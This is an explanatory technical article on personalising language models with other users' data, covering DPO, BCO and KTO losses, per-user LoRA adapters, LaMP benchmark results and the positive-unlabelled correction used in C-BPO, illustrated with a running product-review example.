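# Using Other Users' Data to Personalise a Language Model

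## Aligning a language model to one person

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking from the likely ones. Developers usually train one model and serve it to everybody. Personalising the model means adjusting it so that its text suits one person's tone, choice of phrases and sense of what is worth mentioning. This is difficult mainly because one person provides little text to learn from, so much of the research tries to make up the shortage with text and judgements from other people.

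A woman has written 30 product reviews for an online shop and wants a model to draft her next one, for a kettle, in her style. She opens with the complaint, mentions how long she has owned the product, and never uses exclamation marks. She is the *target user*, the person the model should fit. The other people whose data are used to train her model are *auxiliary users*. *Pooling* is any use of several people's data to train a model for one of them.

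### The average user and the thin history

Chat models get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without drifting far from its starting point. The standard method ignores which annotator made each choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this the assumption of uniform preferences and prove that it leads the reward model to predict the annotators' average preference for every user. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the chatty draft of a review, the fitted reward model puts the chance of preferring it at 70% for every user, including the 30 who preferred the other draft.

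The reviewer has written too little to train a model on her data alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that a separate reward model for each person would in theory fit that person best, given enough of their data. Her 30 reviews of 300 words come to 9,000 words, and many of the models in these experiments have around seven billion adjustable numbers. A model that size can memorise the reviews and still predict poorly how she would write about a kettle.

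Her own history also can't show whether a word is distinctive to her. If "sturdy" turns up in eleven of her reviews, it may be a favourite word of hers or what everyone says about saucepans. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that individuality lies in how a person differs from others, so a method that looks at one history in isolation will tend to miss it.

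### Preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt $x$: a response $y_w$ that someone preferred and a response $y_l$ that they rejected. To turn such choices into something trainable, RLHF usually borrows a 1952 model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

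$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The usual practice was to fit $r$ as a separate network and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that both steps could go. RLHF aims for high reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The best possible model under that aim has a known form:

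$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could possibly give, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

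$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The *implicit reward* $r_\theta$ is the scaled log-ratio of the probability the trained model gives a response to the probability the reference model gives it. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the change is larger when $y_l$ has the higher implicit reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the method's advantage to simpler implementation and steadier training.

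Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, and a draft in the reviewer's manner has a log-probability of −120 under the reference model and −100 under the trained model. Its implicit reward is 0.1 × (−100 + 120) = 2.0. A gushing draft for the same kettle goes from −110 to −120, so its implicit reward is −1.0. The gap is 3.0, and the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(3.0), about 0.05.

A rise of 20 in log-probability multiplies the draft's probability by nearly half a billion. Over a draft of 130 tokens, this means each token became about 17% more likely on average. The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a draft's log-probability. The reference model gave the gushing draft a higher probability than the other draft, but this affects the rewards only through the size of those changes.

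DPO needs pairs of reviews, one preferred and one rejected, but the reviewer's history contains only the reviews she wrote, with no rejected alternative for any product.

### Binary feedback and the reference point

*Binary feedback* marks a single response as good or bad. Two responses in a pair can be compared with each other, but a single response has to be compared with a *reference point* $\delta$ (unrelated to the reference model), which is the implicit reward that divides good responses from bad ones.

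Two methods from 2024 train on data of this sort. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the job as sorting. Their method, BCO, trains the model so that the implicit reward lands above $\delta$ for responses in a thumbs-up set $\mathcal{D}^+$ and below it for responses in a thumbs-down set $\mathcal{D}^-$. At its core is the loss

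$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[-\log \sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[-\log \sigma(-(r_\theta - \delta))\big]$$

Classifying single responses can stand in for comparing pairs because reducing the BCO loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Jung and colleagues prove that the BCO loss is always larger than the DPO loss when the good and bad responses come from the same underlying pairs. The gap between the two losses is smallest when $\delta$ is midway between the rewards of the good and bad responses, so BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint of the two sets' average rewards and smooths it with a moving average.

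With the two kettle drafts, the midpoint is 0.5 and each draft contributes 0.20, for a total of 0.40. With $\delta$ at zero, the total would be 0.44. Both totals are well above the DPO loss of 0.05, so the upper bound is loose here, but it tightens as the rewards move apart.

The full version of BCO also weights each thumbs-down example. Jung and colleagues imagine a deployed model that writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-up set will contain mostly writing prompts and its thumbs-down set mostly coding prompts, which breaks the assumption behind the proof. The weight makes a thumbs-down example count more when its prompt resembles those in the thumbs-up set. In one test with a model of 1.6 billion parameters, using the weight along with the reference point, rather than the reference point alone, raised the win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo's answers from 13.75% to 16.16%. Ma and colleagues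 apply BCO to personalisation but write the loss without this weight. The omission is curious because different users' prompts can differ in the same way, for example when one person reviews kettles and another reviews horror novels.

The other method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), came out two months earlier. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) modelled it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a baseline. In the notation above, the loss is $\lambda_D\,(1 - \sigma(r_\theta - \delta))$ for a good response and $\lambda_U\,(1 - \sigma(\delta - r_\theta))$ for a bad one. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a trainer count good and bad examples differently.

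KTO differs from BCO in how it computes $\delta$. It pairs each prompt in a training batch with a response meant for another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. This gives a rough estimate of how far the model has drifted overall.

BCO and KTO also differ in the shape of their loss. If a response labelled good has an implicit reward 10 below the reference point, its BCO loss is about 10 and keeps growing as the reward falls. Its KTO loss is almost exactly 1 (with $\lambda_D$ at 1), and the curve there is nearly flat, so the example hardly affects training. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as protection against mislabelled data, and acknowledge that it can also discard examples that are hard but correct.

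Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments suggest that the shape of the loss matters more than the reference point, which Ma and colleagues describe as the main difference between KTO and BCO. Removing KTO's reference point lowered its score by 4.0 points on school mathematics problems and 3.6 on mixed reasoning tasks, while giving it a logarithmic loss like BCO's lowered the scores by 11.0 and 9.4. Neither test measured personal style, however, and Jung and colleagues found that KTO failed to align a small model on two of three binary datasets where BCO succeeded.

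One KTO result is directly relevant to people with little history. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples, kept all the bad ones, and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO with a seven-billion-parameter model. The reviewer would be in roughly the same position, with few good examples and many bad ones, if someone can find the bad ones.

### Task adapters and per-user adapters

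Retraining a whole model for each person would take too much computing and storage for millions of users. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) therefore passes over per-user tuning in favour of retrieval, in which a search step picks a few of the person's past texts and places them in the prompt.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each of the model's weight matrices and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, which Ma and colleagues use, the two thin matrices together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A set of added weights like this is called an adapter. A provider can store one for each customer and load it into the shared model when needed.

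In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduce a two-stage method called One PEFT Per User (OPPU). They first hold out the target users and train an adapter on everyone else's examples of a task, so that the model learns what a headline or a product rating looks like in general. They merge that adapter into the model and freeze the result. Then they add a new adapter for each target user and train it only on that person's history, by next-token prediction. The person can keep this *per-user adapter* and need not hand over the history used to train it.

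The *task adapter* from the first stage also works on its own, as a model adapted to the task but not to the person. Ma and colleagues use it as a baseline called TAM. OPPU also pools data across users, because its second stage starts from weights already trained on thousands of other people's examples. People often describe OPPU as the method that uses nobody else's data, but this is true only of its second stage.

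### LaMP, LongLaMP and ROUGE

Most tests of these methods run on LaMP, the benchmark that Salemi and colleagues released in 2023. Each entry has an input, the output that a real person produced, and a profile of the same person's earlier items. Three of the seven tasks are classification:

- deciding which of two papers a researcher will cite
- choosing one of 15 tags for a film
- predicting the star rating that goes with a product review

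The other four tasks involve writing short texts: a news headline in a journalist's style, a title for a scholarly abstract, an email subject line, and a paraphrase of a tweet in its author's style. The email data are private, so most researchers use the remaining tasks. A tester can split the data by user, to see how well a method works for new users, or by time, to see how well a person's older items predict their newer ones. *LongLaMP* (2024) extended the idea to longer writing, including paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts.

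For written output, both benchmarks use ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004 that measure the overlap between the model's text and what the person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reviewer wrote "the kettle boils fast but the lid sticks" and the model wrote "the lid sticks but the kettle boils fast". All eight words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. The longest ordered match is "the kettle boils fast", four words of eight, so ROUGE-L is 0.5. Neither score measures style directly, and a text can share a person's words without sounding like her. ROUGE is still the standard, and *Less Is Personal* (2026) and *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) both report these scores on LaMP's writing tasks.

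Ma and colleagues ran the untuned model, the task adapter and OPPU's per-user adapter on five writing tasks, using a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. Their ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Task | Past texts per target user (average) | Untuned model | Task adapter | Per-user adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstract | 1,297 | 0.341 | 0.357 | 0.378 |
| Product review | 759 | 0.287 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
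| Reddit post | 261 | 0.246 | 0.253 | 0.278 |
| News headline | 270 | 0.119 | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| Paper title | 444 | 0.409 | 0.514 | 0.510 |

Other people's data produced nearly all of the gain on headlines and titles, probably because the untuned model hadn't learned the format. On reviews, almost all of the gain came from the person's own history. This split doesn't always hold. Tan and colleagues, using an older Llama model, found that the per-user adapter raised ROUGE-1 on paper titles from 0.476 to 0.519.

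The column of past texts shows that the published gains come mostly from people with long histories, who least need other users' data. The average target user in the review task had 759 past reviews, 25 times as many as the woman with the kettle. Tan and colleagues chose the 100 people with the longest histories for their main test. They also tested 20 people from each of several activity levels on two tasks. OPPU stayed ahead throughout, but its lead grew with the length of the history.

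### Comparisons, ratings and past writing

Papers on personalisation use "feedback" to mean several kinds of data, and a method built for one kind often can't run on another.

A comparison records that someone preferred one response to another for the same prompt. DPO and the method of Li and colleagues both train on comparisons. Li and colleagues point out that LaMP is not directly applicable to their method, because LaMP contains people's writing but no choices between responses.

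A rating judges one response by itself, with a thumb or a score. BCO and KTO take thumbs. A score needs a cut-off first, and the choice of cut-off matters: Jung and colleagues counted only the top mark of 5 as a thumbs-up in their experiments, so a response with a 4 went into the bad pile. (The stars in LaMP's rating task are no use for this. They are verdicts on blenders and headphones, and say nothing about a model's response.)

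Past writing is what the person wrote before any model was involved, so it contains no verdict on anything a model produced. It is the only data available for the reviewer. The distinction between writing and verdicts is less sharp in the work of Salemi and colleagues, who define a profile as outputs that the user either produced or approved. Her old reviews can be treated as thumbs-up examples, though they provide no thumbs-down examples, and doing so assumes that she would be happy to get more of the same. That assumption is reasonable if she wants a draft in her own manner, but less so if she hopes the model will write better than she does.

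### Two ways to borrow

Other people's data can fill these gaps by contrast or by commonality.

Borrowing by contrast means using auxiliary users' reviews as *negatives*, responses that training makes less likely. Ma and colleagues put the target user's texts in $\mathcal{D}^+$ and other people's in $\mathcal{D}^-$, which gives a BCO-style loss the negative examples it needs without collecting ratings. If other reviewers write "sturdy" as often as the target user does, the increases and decreases in the word's likelihood should roughly cancel, while a habit they don't share, such as her opening with the complaint, should only become more likely. But other people's reviews also contain many things she would gladly have written herself.

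Borrowing by commonality means using everyone's data to learn what reviewers have in common, so that one reviewer's own data need only supply the rest. The task adapter is a simple example. Li and colleagues offer a more refined one for comparison data, representing each user as a vector common to all users plus a personal offset. The common vector can include the majority's tastes as well as common knowledge. When Dong and colleagues tested this approach on three datasets, it predicted people's choices more accurately than separate reward models trained on each person alone, by up to 6%.

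## Using other users' writing as examples to avoid

Ma and colleagues mark the target user's past texts as good and an equal number of texts, drawn at random from auxiliary users' histories, as bad. Training starts from the task adapter, so the model can already produce a passable review or headline. They then tune the model to the target user with a binary-feedback loss, such as BCO's or KTO's, over three passes through both sets. For the woman with the kettle, the training data would be 30 of her own reviews marked good and 30 by other people marked bad.

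### Why DPO does not fit

DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Other users' reviews don't supply these pairs, because two users rarely answer the same prompt. One might review a saucepan and another a tent. When the task is to write a scholarly paper's title from its abstract, a useful match is close to impossible, because the paper has one published title and anyone else with that abstract in their history is a co-author with the same title.

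Pairing the saucepan review with the tent review anyway would break the algebra, because the $\log Z(x)$ terms, which are too expensive to compute, would no longer cancel:

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) = r_\theta(x_1,y_1) - r_\theta(x_2,y_2) + \beta\,\big[\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)\big]$$

BCO and KTO avoid the comparison, but a single reference point $\delta$ then has to serve saucepans and tents alike. (A model can also write a rejected alternative for each of her own prompts, which gives true pairs but a different contrast.)

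### What the contrast can teach

A BCO training step, with $\delta$ held fixed, moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\sigma(\delta - r_\theta)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{auxiliary}}\big[\sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The first term raises the probability of the target user's reviews, and the second lowers the probability of the auxiliary users' reviews. If the reference model is the initial model, every implicit reward starts at zero, and so does $\delta$. Both $\sigma$ factors are then 0.5, so the two sets of reviews have equal weight.

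The other users' reviews provide a base rate for each word, which her own history lacks. If "sturdy" appears in 11 of her 30 reviews and in only one of the other 30, most of the increase in the word's probability from her reviews remains after the model uses the others as examples to avoid.

The auxiliary users' reviews also provide examples of things she leaves out. Her history contains no exclamation marks, but next-token training on it lowers their probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of what she writes instead. If those reviews are full of exclamation marks, the second term lowers their probability directly.

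Unfortunately, two people's histories differ in subject as well as in habits. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories with the help of six articles from the user's history. Replacing the six with a random user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. They then gave the model only the six articles' category labels, and swapping in another user's labels still lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, or 86% of the original drop. When they built the substitute history from other people's articles with the same categories and similar text, the drop shrank to 0.9 points.

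Sorting articles by category is bound to depend on topic more than drafting a review does, and Romanova and colleagues supplied the history as input instead of training against it. Even so, a random person's reviews will probably differ from the user's most obviously in topic. Training can then reduce the loss by making reviews of tents less likely, which does not help the model draft the user's review of a kettle.

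Researchers who steer a model by adding vectors to its internal activations, without training it, face the same difficulty. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes negative examples from other users' histories without matching the topic, and warns that vectors built from a user's history can carry over its content along with its style. *FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controls for content more tightly. It pairs the same past query and recorded response with context that is either relevant to the user or not, so the response is identical on both sides of the contrast.

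### Labels without a verdict

Ma and colleagues label an auxiliary user's text "bad" only because the target user didn't write it, not because either user rejected it. The person who reviewed the tent presumably liked the review well enough to post it, and the target user has never seen it. If the shop trains an adapter for every customer, the same review can be a good example when training its author's adapter and a bad one when training the target user's.

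KTO and BCO were meant for data in which people have judged the responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that every negative example is an undesirable response to its prompt. When they split preference pairs into single labelled responses, they call it naive to count every rejected response as undesirable, even though somebody had compared the two responses and rejected one. Another user's authorship of the tent review is much weaker evidence that she would find it undesirable, since she might dislike it, have no opinion of it, or wish she had written it.

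A *false negative* is a response that training treats as a negative although the target user would have liked it. Nobody asked the target user whether she liked the responses labelled as negatives, so we can't count the false negatives.

### Preference overlap

Suppose two journalists both keep their headlines short, but one likes puns and the other likes to open with a number. A trainer builds a model for the first journalist and uses the second's headlines as negatives. This is meant to make opening numbers less likely, but the loss lowers the probability of the whole headline, so it also penalises brevity. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and BCO attaches one label and one weight to the whole response. Ordinary words that both journalists would use therefore get the same downward weight as the number.

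Ma and colleagues call this problem *preference overlap*. They divide what users share into task knowledge, such as knowing that a headline has to fit its article and stay short, and community taste, such as a liking for the present tense or for leaving out "the". The puns, by contrast, are an individual habit. Ideally, training would leave task knowledge alone, keep a community taste if the target user shares it, and change only individual habits. The labels don't show which category a feature belongs to, and the category can depend on the task. Brevity is part of the task in a headline, but in a product review it may be one person's habit.

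The punster's own headlines are short too, so they push brevity up while the other journalist's push it down. If both write short headlines equally often, and about similar articles, the two effects should roughly cancel. The worse case is a preference that both hold to different degrees. Suppose 85% of the punster's headlines are short, against 95% of everyone else's. A classifier that BCO trained all the way to its optimum, on equal amounts of both, would score each kind of headline by how much more often the punster writes it:

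$$r_\theta - \delta = \log \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{auxiliary}}}$$

The log ratio is log(0.85/0.95) = −0.11 for a short headline and log(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 for a long one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap of 1.21 would raise the log-odds of a long headline by 12.1, multiplying the odds by about 180,000. A journalist who usually writes short headlines would get a model that almost never writes them.

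Real training stops far short of that optimum but moves toward it. It exaggerates differences, so the model learns to avoid a preference that the target user holds only slightly less often than other people. One such difference appears in the headline data that Ma and colleagues used, where the target users' headlines are on average a fifth longer than other users' (18.6 against 15.5).

Even perfect cancellation has a drawback. Next-token training on the punster's headlines strengthens the conventions of headline writing along with the puns, but the contrast does not strengthen the conventions, which count as much as puns towards a ROUGE score.

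Ma and colleagues also tested directly whether BCO suppresses shared text. They trained a general model on a group of users with similar histories, picked one at random as the target user, and ran BCO with the others as negatives. The log-probabilities of the tokens in the others' text fell considerably. Because the users were so alike, they conclude that BCO had suppressed patterns common to the whole group. That is plausible, but BCO is designed to lower the probability of the negatives, so some fall was certain whether or not the patterns were shared. A fall in the log-probabilities of new text by the target user would have been stronger evidence.

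### False negatives in recommender systems

Developers of recommender systems faced this problem long before anyone personalised a language model. A shop records what its customers buy and click on, but seldom what they dislike. Rendle (2021) explains in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* that developers therefore derive "weak negatives" from all the items a user hasn't interacted with. Bayesian personalised ranking, a widely used method from 2009, originally picked its negatives from these items with equal probability, according to *Sampler Design for Bayesian Personalized Ranking by Leveraging View Data* (2018).

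A customer who didn't buy a kettle may not have wanted it, or may never have seen it. In *Trading Hard Negatives and True Negatives*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call an item a "false negative" if the user would have chosen it once she saw it, and note that false negatives can seriously degrade a recommender. Removing them is difficult. The most informative negatives are the "hard" ones, which the model scores almost as highly as the items the user chose. False negatives also get high scores, so a developer who looks for hard negatives will tend to collect false ones too.

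BCO has a similar weakness. The weight on a negative is $\sigma(r_\theta - \delta)$, which is 0.05 for a response three points below the reference point, 0.50 at the reference point and 0.95 three points above. Training therefore pushes hardest against the auxiliary users' reviews that the model scores as most like the target user's own. Jung and colleagues show that KTO's weight has an extra factor, giving $\sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\,\sigma(\delta - r_\theta)$. This peaks at 0.25 at the reference point and drops to 0.05 three points away on either side. In theory, KTO should therefore be less affected by false negatives.

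False negatives are probably a bigger problem for writing than for recommenders. Most customers have no interest in most of a large catalogue, so an item picked at random is usually a true negative. Customers also buy or reject a product as a whole. But almost any competent review contains phrases and conventions the target user would happily use, so nearly every negative example is partly false.

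*Correct and Weight* (2026) describes false negatives as a persistent challenge in recommendation and adjusts the loss with an idea from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Ma and colleagues' corrected method, C-BPO, draws on the same theory. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026) presents a method for finding better candidate negatives, but cautions against treating its output as a customer's actual dislikes.

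### Results without a correction

Ma and colleagues tested plain KTO and BCO on Mistral-7B, with auxiliary users' text as the negatives. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 and then ROUGE-L:

| Task | Task adapter | OPPU | BCO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstract | 0.357 / 0.204 | 0.378 / 0.218 | 0.373 / 0.231 | 0.370 / 0.229 |
| Product review | 0.289 / 0.122 | 0.319 / 0.134 | 0.315 / 0.132 | 0.298 / 0.126 |
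| Reddit post | 0.253 / 0.107 | 0.278 / 0.112 | 0.272 / 0.112 | 0.269 / 0.109 |
| News headline | 0.200 / 0.179 | 0.203 / 0.182 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 0.191 / 0.173 |
| Paper title | 0.514 / 0.456 | 0.510 / 0.454 | 0.507 / 0.443 | 0.491 / 0.431 |

OPPU, whose per-user stage trains only on the target user's own text, has the highest ROUGE-1 of the three personalised methods on every task. On reviews it scores 0.319, against 0.315 for BCO and 0.298 for KTO. On paper titles OPPU scores 0.510, BCO 0.507 and KTO 0.491. The gaps between OPPU and BCO are small and reported without error ranges, so each is weak evidence on its own, but OPPU leads on all five tasks.

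Abstracts are an exception on ROUGE-L, where BCO scores 0.231 and KTO 0.229, against 0.218 for OPPU. Ma and colleagues don't explain this. The target users in this task have the longest histories, and so the most negatives, which may have made the contrast more effective. But that doesn't explain why the result was reversed on ROUGE-1.

The comparison with the task adapter is more worrying, because training began there. BCO and KTO both improved on the adapter for abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts, but lowered ROUGE-1 on headlines and titles. KTO lost 0.023 on titles, over a fifth of what the task adapter had gained over the untuned model, while OPPU lost only 0.004. On headlines and titles, the model had probably gained most from learning the format, which all users share, so preference overlap would produce this pattern.

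Differences in topic could also be part of the explanation, since Ma and colleagues leave out BCO's prompt weight. When Jung and colleagues deliberately made the good and bad prompts uneven, KTO and the unweighted BCO did worse than their starting model on one of two tasks, while the full BCO did better than it. However, Ma and colleagues found that KTO and BCO did worse when the negatives came from the users most similar to the target. Similar users should differ less in topic and share more preferences, so this result favours overlap in preferences as the main cause.

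KTO did worse than BCO on all ten scores, although its loss should protect it better against false negatives. The implicit rewards may never have moved far enough from the reference point for that protection to matter. The learning rate may also have put KTO at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both methods, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO.

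OPPU's learning rate was higher still, by a factor of 10 or 100 depending on the task, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. A run with the same loss and settings but no auxiliary text would have isolated it. But a low learning rate can't fully explain why BCO and KTO fell behind, because C-BPO used the same rate and the same kind of negatives and beat OPPU on all ten scores.

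## Correcting for what users share

C-BPO, Ma and colleagues' corrected method, deals with preference overlap by estimating how much of the loss on other people's text comes from shared material and subtracting that amount. The subtraction comes from positive-unlabelled learning, in which only some of the positive examples are labelled.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Medical records are a typical case because they usually list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient is free of, and diabetes often goes undiagnosed (Bekker and Davis, 2020, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*). A classifier trained with every undiagnosed patient labelled as healthy would learn to miss the disease.

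To correct for hidden positives, it is enough to know what share of the collection they make up. Suppose an online shop has lost the author names on 100 reviews but knows that 20 of them are by the woman with the kettle. It also has 30 other reviews known to be hers, and it wants a classifier that recognises her writing. The classifier incurs a penalty whenever it leans towards "hers" on a review labelled "not hers". If the shop labels all 100 anonymous reviews "not hers", the average penalty is 0.50, for a total of 50. If it labels her 30 known reviews "not hers", the average penalty on those is 1.20. Her 20 anonymous reviews should be much like her known ones, so they account for about 20 × 1.20 = 24 of the total of 50. The other 80 anonymous reviews account for the remaining 26, or 0.325 each on average.

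In general, let $\alpha$ be the share of positives in the unlabelled collection, and let $R^-$ be the average loss from labelling a set of examples negative. The loss on the whole collection is a weighted average of the losses on its two parts:

$$R^-_{\text{unlabelled}} = \alpha\,R^-_{\text{positive}} + (1-\alpha)\,R^-_{\text{negative}}$$

Rearranging gives the loss on the true negatives without identifying any of them:

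$$(1-\alpha)\,R^-_{\text{negative}} = R^-_{\text{unlabelled}} - \alpha\,R^-_{\text{positive}}$$

This only works if the known positives are representative of the hidden ones. The usual form of this assumption, which Bekker and Davis call "selected completely at random", is that every positive example has the same chance of being labelled, whatever its attributes. The assumption often fails for diagnosed patients, because people with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor.

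### From the identity to the loss

Write $z = r_\theta - \delta$ for a response's *margin*, its implicit reward measured from the reference point. BCO's losses for a good and a bad response are then

$$\ell_+(z) = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \ell_-(z) = -\log\sigma(-z)$$

Ma and colleagues treat the auxiliary texts as unlabelled instead of bad, and replace BCO's average of $\ell_-$ over them with the estimate above:

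$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{raw}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell_+(z)] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{auxiliary}}[\ell_-(z)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell_-(z)]\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ becomes the *overlap coefficient*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula is plain BCO. Ma and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ before training, using a classifier built to distinguish the target user's texts from other people's.

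Suppose that early in training the woman's reviews all have a margin of 0.4 and the other reviewers' have a margin of −0.4. The loss $\ell_+$ on her reviews and the loss $\ell_-$ on the others are both 0.513, so the BCO loss is 1.026. If her reviews were labelled bad, the loss on each would be 0.913. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the corrected negative term is (0.513 − 0.2 × 0.913) / 0.8 = 0.413, and the total loss is 0.926.

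The subtracted term causes a problem later, because $\ell_-$ on her reviews grows without limit as their margin grows. A trainer could then push the total loss towards minus infinity just by making her 30 reviews more and more probable. A model with millions of adjustable weights can do this by memorising the reviews.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated the problem on images. They trained a small network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The training loss fell below zero, while the loss on new images ended up higher than that of a network trained on just 100 positives and 50 true negatives. An average loss on real negatives can't be less than zero, so they put a floor under the estimate. With the floor, the network had the lowest loss on new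 images of the three. C-BPO adopts the same floor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C-BPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell_+(z)] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{auxiliary}}[\ell_-(z)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell_-(z)]\Big\}$$

In practice, Kiryo and colleagues went further. When the estimate for a small batch of examples falls below a set tolerance, their algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. They also recommend a loss with an upper limit, but C-BPO keeps BCO's logarithmic loss, which has none. C-BPO's published formula includes only the maximum, which stops the negative term from contributing but doesn't reverse the step.

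### Separate moving averages for the reference point

The last change is to $\delta$, which C-BPO sets halfway between two running averages, one of the implicit rewards of the target user's texts and one of those of the auxiliary texts. It updates both averages with each new batch.

This is meant to keep $\delta$ steady when there is much more auxiliary text than target text. For example, a batch might contain two of the woman's reviews, each with an implicit reward of 1, and six by other people, each with −1. The average reward is −0.5, but the midpoint between the two groups is 0, so a reference point at −0.5 would be too close to the other people's reviews.

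Ma and colleagues say that standard BCO has this weakness because it averages the two kinds of text jointly. But the formula they print for BCO is already a midpoint of two separate averages, which Jung and colleagues also smooth. C-BPO's version probably helps most with small batches, which might contain only one or two of the woman's reviews, or none. A running average can carry over information from earlier batches. This should matter less in the main experiments, which used equal amounts of both kinds of text.

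### How the correction changes a training step

The correction is meant to stop training from suppressing what users share. The published loss makes it possible to calculate whether it does. (The numbers from here to the end of the discussion of the floor are calculations, not measurements.)

While the floor is inactive, the upward push on a target text's log-probability and the downward push on an auxiliary text's, leaving out the common factor $\beta$, are

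$$\text{up} = \sigma(-z) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma(z), \qquad \text{down} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma(z)$$

At the start of training every margin is zero, and both pushes equal 0.5/(1−α). The correction enlarges both by the same factor, so their balance is the same as under BCO. If both journalists write short headlines equally often, the first step protects brevity no more than it did under BCO. Ma and colleagues name AdamW as the optimiser for their supervised training, and AdamW adjusts for the overall size of the pushes. If they used it here as well, the first steps of the two methods would be nearly identical.

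A difference appears once training has begun to separate the two kinds of text. Suppose the target texts have a margin of $+m$ and the auxiliary texts a margin of $-m$. A feature that is equally common in both gets the upward push from one side and the downward push from the other, and the difference is

$$\text{up} - \text{down} = \frac{\alpha\,\big(2\sigma(m) - 1\big)}{1-\alpha}$$

Under plain BCO, with $\alpha$ at zero, the two cancel at every $m$. Under C-BPO the result is positive as soon as $m$ is, so training makes shared features more likely. The table gives the upward push on target text, then the downward push on auxiliary text:

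| α | m = 0 | m = 0.4 | m = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain BCO) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0 (floor active) |

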